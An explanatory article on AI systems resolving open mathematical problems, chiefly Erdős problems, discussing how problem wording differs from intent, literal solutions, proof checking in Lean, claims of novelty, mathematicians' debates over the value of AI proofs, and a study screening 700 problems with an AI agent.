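# When AI solves a mathematical problem as written: wording, intent and what counts as an advance

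## What it takes to state a problem and to settle it

An open problem in mathematics is a question that is stated precisely enough to be proved or disproved and that nobody is known to have answered. Since late 2025, AI systems have answered such problems in growing numbers. Many of the problems came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before his death in 1996. Some of the answers are correct for the problem as written but don't address the question that Erdős, or whoever posed it, had in mind. Mathematicians disagree about how much such answers are worth.

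A problem's *formulation* is its exact written statement, including its definitions, conditions and quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"). The *intended problem* is the question that the proposer or the research community wanted answered, as far as anyone can reconstruct it. A *literal solution* correctly answers the formulation but does not answer the intended problem.

### From a question to a formulation

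Erdős scattered his questions through papers, lectures and letters, and did not always word them carefully. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website. Where Erdős was ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom also tells visitors to the site that he sometimes rewrites a statement to make it easier to read, and asks them to report any accidental change to its content. He and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, faced the same choices when they picked 68 open conjectures on which to test AI systems. When a problem contained several candidate questions, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, kept the one that best caught the "spirit" of the problem, which was usually the hardest.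 So at least one person has normally interpreted a question before an AI system receives it.

One conjecture from that list makes a good toy example. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is the claim that for every whole number n > 2 there are integers 1 ≤ x < y < z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

As of August 2026 nobody had a proof or a counterexample. Most of the cases are easy. If n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, write n = 4k + 3. Then 4/n = 1/(k+1) + 1/((k+1)(4k+3)), and the identity 1/m = 1/(m+1) + 1/(m(m+1)) splits the last fraction in two, which makes three fractions in all. Similar identities dispose of every even n. What remains is n = 4k + 1, and all the difficulty sits there. Now drop the condition that x, y and z be positive, and ask only for three different integers. Since

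4/(4k+1) = 1/k − 1/(k(4k+1)),

splitting the last fraction as before finishes the proof. Anyone who reads "integers" and overlooks "positive" ends up with a complete and correct argument for a statement of no interest to number theorists.

Other small changes to the conjecture would also make it false or trivial. If the range included n = 2, the conjecture would be false, because three different positive unit fractions add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, which is less than 4/2. That failure has no bearing on larger n. If "for every n" were changed to "for infinitely many n", the multiples of four would be enough to prove it.

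The order of the quantifiers also matters. Problem 1159 on Bloom's site concerns finite projective planes, which are finite systems of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one common line and any two lines cross at exactly one point. *FrontierMath Erdős* lists the conjecture that there is a single number C such that every finite projective plane has a set of points meeting each line at least once and at most C times. If C may differ from plane to plane, the statement is trivially true, because the set of all points works with C equal to the number of points on a line.

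A change of definition is harder to spot because the wording can stay the same. Problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of the numbers up to N that are in the set as N grows. That share may never settle on one value, so mathematicians also use an upper density, the highest level to which it keeps returning, and a lower density, the lowest. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density was still open.

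### Five questions about a solution

People who say AI has "solved" a problem may mean several things at once: that the proof is correct, that the formulation matches the intended problem, and that the result is new, difficult or useful. Different people settle these matters by different means, and establishing one is weak evidence about the rest.

Correctness has the firmest procedure. Traditionally, referees read the proof, and some tests of AI still work that way. In the second round of First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions. Software now does much of this checking. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a person or an AI system writes out a statement and its proof, and a small trusted program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An accepted proof establishes the formal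 statement, which is the statement as written in Lean.

Experts in the field have to judge whether that formulation matches the intended problem. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, noted that they must do this even when a proof is written in Lean. Nobody can now ask Erdős what he intended. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 in January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, qualified the claim, writing that AI had solved it in the spirit of the problem "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community". Adamczewski and Bloom used software to produce Lean versions of the problems in their test that did not yet have one, and Bloom then compared each version with the original.

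Checking that a result is new requires a literature search, and these searches often miss earlier solutions. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333 and described it as the first problem that a language model had resolved fully on its own. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős himself had settled the question. AI is also good at finding such papers. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open, asked ChatGPT about it and received a reference.

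These accidents all arise from the word "open", which on Bloom's site means only that Bloom knows of no published solution. He warns in *Erdős Problem #486* that the status reflects his current belief and that papers he has not seen may already contain the answer. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain the word as meaning that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a solution on the internet and failed to find it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, but the model had located existing papers. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. The same caution still applies to the many problems listed without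 a resolution, which *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026) counted as 645 out of 1,221 on 17 October 2026.

Nobody officially certifies that a problem was hard, and the number of years it stood open is a poor guide. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. A record of published attempts and partial results is better evidence. The prize money Erdős offered is also better evidence, up to a point, though he was inconsistent about the amounts. Computing costs are now another measure. In the tests that *FrontierMath Erdős* describes, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47. It solved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps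 my first serious problem", in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. Those figures show what was hard for one model, and human specialists might well rank the problems differently. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem may need only a small tweak that everyone had missed.

Usefulness takes the longest to judge. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) breaks "solving" a problem into a sequence of tasks: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He considers the last task the most valuable and the least open to automation. Mathematicians have begun to call much of the later work *digestion*, which means turning a correct proof into ideas that people understand and can reuse. Journals judge results earlier, but it is hard to tell how much their verdicts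 reflect newness, difficulty or interest. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

Prize bodies set their own conditions. The Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems* lists four for collecting one of Erdős's rewards today: a publication by Erdős that documents the offer, a solution in a reputable peer-reviewed journal, acceptance by the mathematical community, and no earlier solution in a similar venue. None concerns difficulty. Erdős himself was more capricious. András Hajnal recalled solving a $250 problem and receiving $50 because Erdős did not like the proof.

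### Where the formulation and the intended problem part

A mismatch between wording and intent can start with the proposer. Problem 75 concerns infinite graphs (networks of points and links) that need uncountably many colours to give every two linked points different colours. In a 1995 paper, Erdős left out a condition on the size of the graph, though he had stated the problem correctly elsewhere. Bloom's site faithfully reproduced the flawed version. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems. They learned of the slip only when they consulted outside experts, after the agent had correctly solved the version on the site.

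Transcription errors enter later, when somebody copies, shortens or translates a sound statement. A website may omit a condition that the original paper contained. Automated collection adds to the risk. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which scanned tens of thousands of papers for open problems and had AI attempt them, lists incorrect extraction of the statement as one way an attempt can fail. Translation into Lean can also introduce an error called misformalization, which *OEIS Open* (2026) describes as a Lean statement that does not reflect the conjecture the mathematician intended.

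A problem may also depend on conventions that the solver was never told. Problem 7 is the conjecture that a covering system exists whose moduli are all odd and greater than 1. A covering system is a finite list of conditions of the form "leaves remainder a on division by m" such that every integer satisfies at least one; the numbers m are the moduli. Specialists assume here that the moduli are all different. A solver who does not know this can answer at once with the remainders 0, 1 and 2 on division by 3. In the Aletheia study, unstated conventions accounted for most of the mismatches, because Feng and colleagues had not given the agent the definitions on Bloom's site.

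The distinction affects what to do next and how to judge the solver. Checking the statement against its source will reveal a copying error but may not reveal a slip by the proposer, so the remedy for a slip is to read the proposer's other papers or ask a specialist. When a convention is missing, the formulation may be clear to the proposer's intended readers, and the fault lies with the instructions, or with a solver who should have wondered why the question was so easy.

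### AI in mathematics at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, AI systems can settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, though their success rate on fixed lists of hard problems is still low. In November 2025 Bubeck and colleagues described GPT-5's new results as "modest in scope". A year later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages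 and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". AI also produced the 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, however, GPT-6 Astra resolved only 2 of 68 conjectures on a budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none. The same model led on *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a wider set of open problems in the theoretical sciences, with a judged solve rate of 14%. OpenAI used internal systems to propose solutions to 21 of the open problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), and the mathematicians who had assembled the benchmark accepted 10 as genuine. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) found that the share of new mathematics preprints disclosing some use of AI rose from about 5% in March 2026 to 24% in August, and that these preprints reported 510 named open problems as fully resolved with substantive help from AI.

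## The arguments over what makes a solution an advance

A count of resolved problems gives every solution the same weight, but mathematicians value some more than others. In September 2026 two groups of them reacted very differently to a single result. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Two days later, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society celebrated the result as "a milestone in the history of mathematics". It also noted that the solution closely followed a strategy of Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and objected that outsiders could not use OpenAI's model. The next day 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the discipline's highest honour, published a declaration, which Tao, one of the signatories,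 posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark was "detrimental to the science of mathematics".

The two groups disagreed about the purpose of solving a problem, not about whether the proof was correct. The value of a literal solution depends on the same question. Some mathematicians judge a solution by the wording of the problem and others by the question behind it. Many care more about what people understand afterwards, or about the tools that the work yields. One argument for literal solutions is that they can expose a fault in the problem's statement.

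### The written statement

The applied mathematician Lloyd N. Trefethen observes in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* that mathematics is the only discipline in which people can pose a problem and "unambiguously solve it a century later". This works only if the wording does not change. The solver and the judge read the same public text, which neither can adjust after seeing the answer, and the theorem's truth does not depend on anyone remembering the background.

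A fixed wording restrains both critics and companies. A critic who appeals to the proposer's intent instead can always raise another objection. Suppose an AI system refutes a conjecture with one small number. The critic can reply that the proposer obviously meant large numbers. If the system then settles the large numbers with a short trick, the critic can say that the proposer wanted a general method. Each reply may be sincere. Companies have the opposite temptation, to announce any answer to any version of a famous question.

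An argument in *A beginning for mathematics*, by the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026), counts against judging a solution only by whether it answers the problem as worded. A computer or a monkey could start from the standard axioms and apply rules of deduction forever. To make sure it also resolved open problems, it could "conjecture all mathematical propositions in alphabetical order". Each of its answers would be correct for the statement as written, but hardly any would interest anyone.

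A defender of the wording can reply that the rule covers only statements people chose to pose, and nobody posed those questions. But people choose a statement because they want to know something, so this reply brings intent back in. The defender can still keep a rule of procedure, under which people argue about the wording first and then accept whatever answer comes. The tests in *FrontierMath Erdős* followed this rule, since the checking software accepted only a proof of the exact statement Bloom had chosen or of its negation. This is the right rule for a prize, a bet or a benchmark, but it does not show how much anyone has learned from the answer.

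### The question behind the wording

In November 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved the Lean version of an Erdős problem. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard responded that, before "everyone goes crazy", somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right. His caution reflects the view that a statement is a means of asking a question. On this view, one can test a solution by considering whether the person who asked the question would drop it or reword it after reading the solution. Someone who receives a proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture with negative integers allowed will add the word "positive" and ask again, because the question they meant to ask is still open.

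Finding out what the person wanted is difficult. Erdős is dead, and although Bloom suggested in the same discussion that Erdős might have miswritten the problem, he immediately called this "pure speculation". Even when a problem is well documented, the reasons for caring about it can change. Trefethen, writing in 2026, argues that this happened to three of the Clay Institute's seven problems, all three of which were still open.

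His first example is the Riemann hypothesis. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x. A smooth function, Li(x), approximates it well, and the original question was how large the error could get. The hypothesis says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one vertical line, where the real part is 1/2. If it is true, the error is at most a constant times √x log x. If some zero has a real part β greater than 1/2, the error exceeds

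C · x^β / log x

for arbitrarily large x, where C is a positive constant. In 1859 Riemann had calculated only a handful of zeros, so a failure could have had large effects. Researchers have since computed more than twelve trillion, all of them on the line. Roughly speaking, a zero off the line would now have to lie so far out that C would be about 10⁻¹³. Trefethen believes that current computers could not detect the effect on the count of primes. He quotes the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who said in April 2026 that he knew of no "knockout consequences" of the hypothesis and that it becomes interesting in its generalized form.

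The second example is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Programmers have found methods for hard problems that are slow in the worst case but usually fast in practice, although in the early 1970s it seemed that faster machines would only widen the gap between easy and hard problems. The largest travelling-salesman problems that computers have solved are now about a thousand times bigger than when Cook, Levin and Karp framed the question. For Navier–Stokes, Trefethen expected that any flow that develops infinite speeds would need such finely tuned starting conditions that it would never occur in a real fluid. If someone proved that such flows exist, he wrote, the next scientific task would be to understand why they matter so little.

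Trefethen suspects a selection effect. Measurable consequences give researchers something to work with, so the problems that stay unsolved for a century tend to have few of them. He admits that few of the people who discussed his drafts entirely agreed with him. Still, his examples are a serious difficulty for anyone who ties a solution's value to the problem's original purpose, because even a perfect proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come too late to serve that purpose.

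We can resolve this by separating the question from the reasons for asking it. Mathematicians' reasons for caring about the zeros changed between 1859 and 2026, but they were still asking whether the zeros all lie on the line, and a proof would answer that. A solution that satisfies only the literal wording answers a different question, so it fails whatever the reasons for asking were. Judging whether two questions are the same is much easier than reconstructing a dead mathematician's motives, though it still takes an expert, and experts may disagree.

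### Human understanding

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He refused to begin with the question of how they prove theorems, because it assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computation. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the result, and that they wanted to understand why it was true. His other example was people new to computers, who may print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they have no use for it.

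Thurston also explained why a written statement captures only part of what its author has in mind. A derivative, the basic object of calculus, can be a slope, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or a rule for manipulating symbols. Mathematicians hold several of these pictures at once, but he observed that the differences between them "start to evaporate" when someone writes down a precise definition. An AI system that works from the written statement alone therefore starts with only part of what the author had in mind.

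Tao (2026) applied the same outlook to the fluid equations in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. On 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement, he summarised related work by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and wrote that solving such problems "is only a proxy goal" for developing understanding and insight. Without that understanding, he wrote, even the Navier–Stokes problem would matter far less to mathematics than popular accounts suggest. The medallists' declaration four days later uses nearly the same phrase, "only a tool and proxy". Peter Scholze, another signatory, had written in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics".

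Not every mathematician sees the job this way. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agreed with much of the declaration but described a spectrum from people who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to people who want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He thought it healthy to have both, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was "wrong".

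Another objection is that truth is useful even to people who do not understand the proof. Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, lists the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the statements that AI has recently proved. Number theorists had already derived many results by assuming it. A correct proof, even an unreadable one, immediately turns those results into theorems. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues more generally in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested, so they can build on machine-checked ones too. Thomas Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and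 civilization".

Thurston faced a version of this complaint in the 1990s, when Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. He wrote his essay in reply. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending himself, a habit that Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor have criticised. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and from "the ultimate goal of proof in the written record". They were worried about insight without a complete proof. A long Lean proof that nobody can read raises the opposite problem, because it fully meets their demand for proof but provides none of the understanding Thurston wanted.

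Thurston's best defence is that he never dismissed truth. He wrote that people wanted understanding "in addition to knowledge that the theorem is true". On that reading, an opaque proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would be an advance, though mathematicians would still need to understand it. The medallists' stronger claim, that understanding is the primary goal and solving problems only a tool, is a value judgment. Many mathematicians share it, but Gowers and Hales show that the profession as a whole does not. Litt, who wants human understanding himself, says that mathematicians have no consensus about their goals.

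### Why solved problems used to be good evidence of insight

The declaration's use of the word "proxy" also implies a factual argument that does not depend on anyone's values. People measure a proxy because it usually goes along with something harder to measure. The medallists called famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses" and wrote that solving one had been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods".

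When specialists have tried the known methods on a problem for decades and failed, the one who finally solves it has probably found an idea that the others lacked, and must have understood the argument to construct it. To get credit, the solver then has to persuade referees and colleagues, who ask for explanations. Years of talks and simplifications follow, and with luck the idea ends up in a textbook. The solution therefore serves as a sign of insight, which nobody needs to measure directly because a human solver could hardly have succeeded without it.

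This inference depends on how rarely attempts without a new idea succeed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one serious attempt in 100 contains a new idea and that half of those attempts succeed, while attempts without a new idea succeed once in 10,000 tries. A million attempts then produce 5,000 solutions with a new idea and 99 without, so about 98% of solutions contain one. Now suppose a solver combines known techniques so quickly and persistently that attempts without a new idea succeed once in 20 tries. Those attempts now produce 49,500 solutions, and the share of solutions with a new idea falls to about 9%. New ideas are as common as before, but a solution is much weaker evidence that somebody had one.

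An AI proof may also contain a new idea that no person has yet extracted. Lean removes much of the need to persuade other mathematicians, because it can accept a proof that no referee could follow, as it did with the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. The New Yorker's profile of Tao, in a passage quoted in Fitzgerald's *The Year Math Changed Forever* (2026), describes a possible "decoupling" of "problem-solving and insight". A measure tends to lose its value once people make it their target, a related effect that economists call Goodhart's law. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao cites Goodhart's original paper on monetary policy.

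Universities strained the proxy long before AI companies did. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appeared in Proofs and Prompts alongside Nguyen's, points out that hiring committees count papers and that journals compete for results. He finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and "then blame machines" for producing it efficiently.

Some AI solutions still bring insight, but somebody has to read them to find out which. GPT-6 Astra's proofs for *FrontierMath Erdős* include one of the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. According to this conjecture, a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every possible tree on k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops and n is at least k. The proof works by counting orderings of the points in two ways. Bloom calls it "surprisingly short and elegant", and any specialist can learn the idea from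 it. But he writes that it will take some time even to work out how the same model's proof of problem 571, also about networks, relates to earlier research.

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that an OpenAI result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have deserved a Fields Medal if a human had achieved it, as the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI가 수학 난제 풀자 술렁인 수학계⋯검증 가능성 두고 논쟁*. The proxy argument also offers a reason for this distinction other than prejudice. If the medal rewards the insight that a human solver must have had, then it matters who solved the problem, even though the written statement is the same.

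The proxy fails more simply with a literal solution than with an opaque proof, because the solver avoids the difficulty that made the problem a good test. The solution is therefore no evidence of an idea that could overcome that difficulty. Human solvers can avoid it in the same way, but a specialist who finds a three-line answer to a famous question usually suspects a flaw in the wording before announcing anything.

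### Tools and good questions

Some mathematicians judge a problem by what its solution makes possible. In the discussion of problem 124, Timothy Chow credited Erdős with an "uncanny ability" to pick problems whose solutions would probably produce tools for a common difficulty. Chow wants AI systems to learn to make such conjectures, according to Nguyễn and colleagues' thread. On this view, a literal solution usually falls short because an argument that exploits a missing condition is useless when the condition holds.

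Solving a problem as written may also leave the harder part of the work undone. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Litt as saying that in his own research, finding the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) is "often much more difficult than proving" it. He describes his research as a search for the most basic situation in which understanding fails.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career. He considers Theorem 0.5 in an old preprint his second-best result. Its proof needed only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra once the preliminaries were right, and writing down the exact statement was also straightforward. The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Bessis never submitted the preprint to a journal, but one of its definitions became what he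 calls a magic ingredient in his solution of a well-known problem about reflection groups, and that solution made his reputation. He now describes the David who solved the problem as "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

This standard has two weaknesses. Nobody can apply it on the day a solution is announced, and unsolved problems are fruitful too. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and found that the second list went up in equal steps. He did not prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials better for the rest of his education. If failed attempts are so productive, any solution, literal or not, might seem to destroy something valuable. András Juhász of Oxford rejects that conclusion in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026).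 He wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics, but he sees no reason to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

Specialists can at least forecast which problems will lead to new ideas. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for his benchmark partly because he thought their solutions would very probably contain important new ideas. Other mathematicians can check that forecast as solutions arrive. Mathematicians can also use this kind of judgement to choose which problems AI systems attempt. Braverman urges them to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen, as if they were spectators.

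### Counterexamples that repair a statement

A literal solution can be a contribution in its own right if it shows what the statement should have been. The classic account of how this happens is *Proofs and Refutations*, a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos that came out in 1976. It takes the form of a conversation in a classroom about a formula of Leonhard Euler's. Take a solid with flat faces and count its corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F). Then

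V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a triangular pyramid has 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, so that the claim becomes V − E + F = 1. Drawing diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle doesn't change the total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The teacher then removes the triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

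The students then produce solids for which the formula is false.

| Solid | V − E + F | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | The surface is in two separate pieces, so removing one face does not let it lie flat |
| Picture frame with bevelled sides | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | The surface goes around a hole and will not lie flat either |
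| Cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of one face | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | One face is a ring, and a line from its inner to its outer boundary adds an edge but no new face |

One student wants to declare that such objects were never polyhedra. This appeals to intent and saves the formula by changing the definition whenever a new exception turns up. A more cautious response is to claim the formula only for solids without dents or holes, but this excludes many solids for which the formula holds. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails and add the condition it needs to the theorem. The improved theorem requires that the surface can be laid flat after one face is removed, and that any line between two corners of a face divides that face in two.

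The exceptions then fit a more general formula. For a connected closed surface with g holes and no ring-shaped faces, V − E + F equals 2 − 2g. The picture frame has one hole and gives 0. The hollow cube has two surfaces without holes, which contribute 2 each. Mathematicians now call V − E + F the Euler characteristic and use it to tell surfaces apart.

Literal solutions of open problems are rarely as informative as the picture frame. Lakatos distinguished counterexamples to a conjecture from counterexamples to a step in its proof, which *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) calls "global" and "local". The picture frame was both, so it led the class to the faulty step. An open problem has no accepted proof in which to look for a faulty step. The fault in its wording is also often trivial. For example, settling the Erdős–Straus conjecture with negative integers shows only that the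 problem's statement left out the word "positive".

The literal solution is still a proof, and readers can ask which feature of the statement it exploited. Joseph Myers, another participant in the thread that Nguyễn and colleagues began, describes problems whose literal statement is much easier than the proposer intended. Someone can then reword them to keep the intended idea and rule out the easy argument. How much such a repair contributes depends on how much mathematics it takes. Restoring the word "positive" takes none, whereas finding that the answer to problem 741 depends on the kind of density tells number theorists something they may not have known.

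### Accepted human results under the same standards

Any standard that mathematicians apply to AI should also make sense when applied to work they already accept. They treat the four-colour problem and the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, as solved, but these results might not count under a standard that requires somebody to understand the whole proof. In his reply to the declaration, Nguyen notes that the proof of the classification is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

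The classification differs from an unreadable proof by an AI system because, as Chow points out, people had to break it into separate pieces before they could attack it, so each piece had human authors who knew how it worked. That is a reason to value the classification more as a source of understanding, but not to deny that the AI system has solved its problem. The proof of the four-colour theorem also depended on a computation that no person had followed step by step.

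The worry that solving problems too quickly can harm a field also predates AI. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* recounts that Thurston rapidly solved a number of open problems when he first began studying foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Thurston recalled in an essay that other mathematicians then left the subject, partly because they thought he was leaving little in it to solve. His theorems still counted as advances, but he later put more effort into helping others follow his ideas.

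Judging by intent fits the accepted results better. Appel and Haken answered the question people had been asking about maps, and so did the mathematicians who classified the simple groups. The Erdős–Straus conjecture has an easy proof if negative integers are allowed. Anyone who knows algebra can fully understand that proof, but it does not answer the question number theorists are asking, so understanding a proof is not enough to make it an advance. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, yet mathematical progress stalls. He does not predict this, but the possibility makes sense only if progress means more than accumulating correct answers.

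## Screening whole lists of open problems

Announcements of individual successes cannot show how often AI systems answer the wording of a problem but miss the question behind it. "Successes are announced and failures are not," Tao observed in a 2026 lecture, which *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Surveys of published papers have the same bias. Jin and colleagues counted 510 reported resolutions, 71% of the named open problems in their sample, but mathematicians seldom write papers about failed attempts. To learn how often a system fails, and in what ways, somebody has to run it on a whole list of problems and publish all the results.

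### Aletheia and 700 open problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, the Google DeepMind study that uncovered the slip in problem 75 screened all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng and colleagues gave the problems to their agent, Aletheia, which wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose. A built-in verifier, which also worked in prose, picked out 212 answers that might be correct. The team did not have enough experts to read answers to all 700 problems, so nobody knows how many correct answers the verifier rejected.

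Human graders then cut the pool to 27 candidates. Most of the graders were not specialists in the problems they were reading, so they worked quickly and accepted some mistakes. Specialists on the team then reviewed those candidates and asked outside experts about any correct solution that might not be new. Twelve of the 212 answers could not be clearly graded, some because the question was open-ended. The results for the other 200 were as follows.

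| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct for the wording, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier therefore passed more than two wrong answers for every correct one. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (about 79%) were literal solutions.

Most of the 50 arose because the agent had not received the definitions. One example is the word "convolution", which means a way of combining two sequences f and g into a third. In additive convolution, the nth term is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n. In Dirichlet convolution, the sum runs over pairs with ab = n. If every term of both sequences is 1 and only positive a and b count, the twelfth term is 11 in the additive version and 6 in the Dirichlet version, because 12 has six divisors. Both definitions are standard, and a question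 that is hard for one may be easy for the other. A smaller number exploited real flaws in the problem statements. These solutions were often trivial, but the one for problem 75 took real mathematics.

The 79% figure is a share of correct answers only, and an easy misreading is far more likely than a hard problem to yield a correct answer. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many Erdős problems are badly worded or how likely an AI system is to misread one. Fifty out of 700 is about 7%, and even that is not an error rate for Bloom's site, since the site defined most of the terms that the agent misunderstood.

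For the same reason, the figure should fall as systems improve, even if they misread just as many problems. Suppose that 50 problems on a list of 700 have an easy misreading, and that every system answers the misreading in all 50. Aletheia answered 13 of the other 650 as intended. A stronger system that answered a fifth of them would produce 130 intended solutions and the same 50 literal ones, so the literal share would drop to 28%. Supplying the definitions would lower it further. The 79% therefore describes one agent working without a glossary in one week of 2025, and does not predict the rate for systems released a year later. The study does show that most of a set of correct answers can be literal solutions, and that finding this out takes a lot of expert time.

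### The thirteen that met the intended problem

Feng and colleagues sorted the remaining thirteen answers by what the agent had contributed.

| Category | Problems | What Aletheia produced |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 652, 1051 | A full solution that the team could not find in earlier work |
| Partial solution | 654, 1040 | The first correct answer to one part of the problem |
| Independent rediscovery | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | Its own solution to a problem that people had already solved |
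| Literature identification | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | A reference to a published solution |

Only four of the thirteen solutions appear to be new. That count fell from nine as the team, outside experts and finally readers of the preprint found older work. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives an earlier count of five. The team spent longer searching the literature and checking the intended meaning of the problems than checking the proofs. For the rediscoveries, they also read the logs of the agent's reasoning to check that it had not copied the older solution. But the agent could have absorbed an argument in training without leaving any trace in the logs, a risk the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

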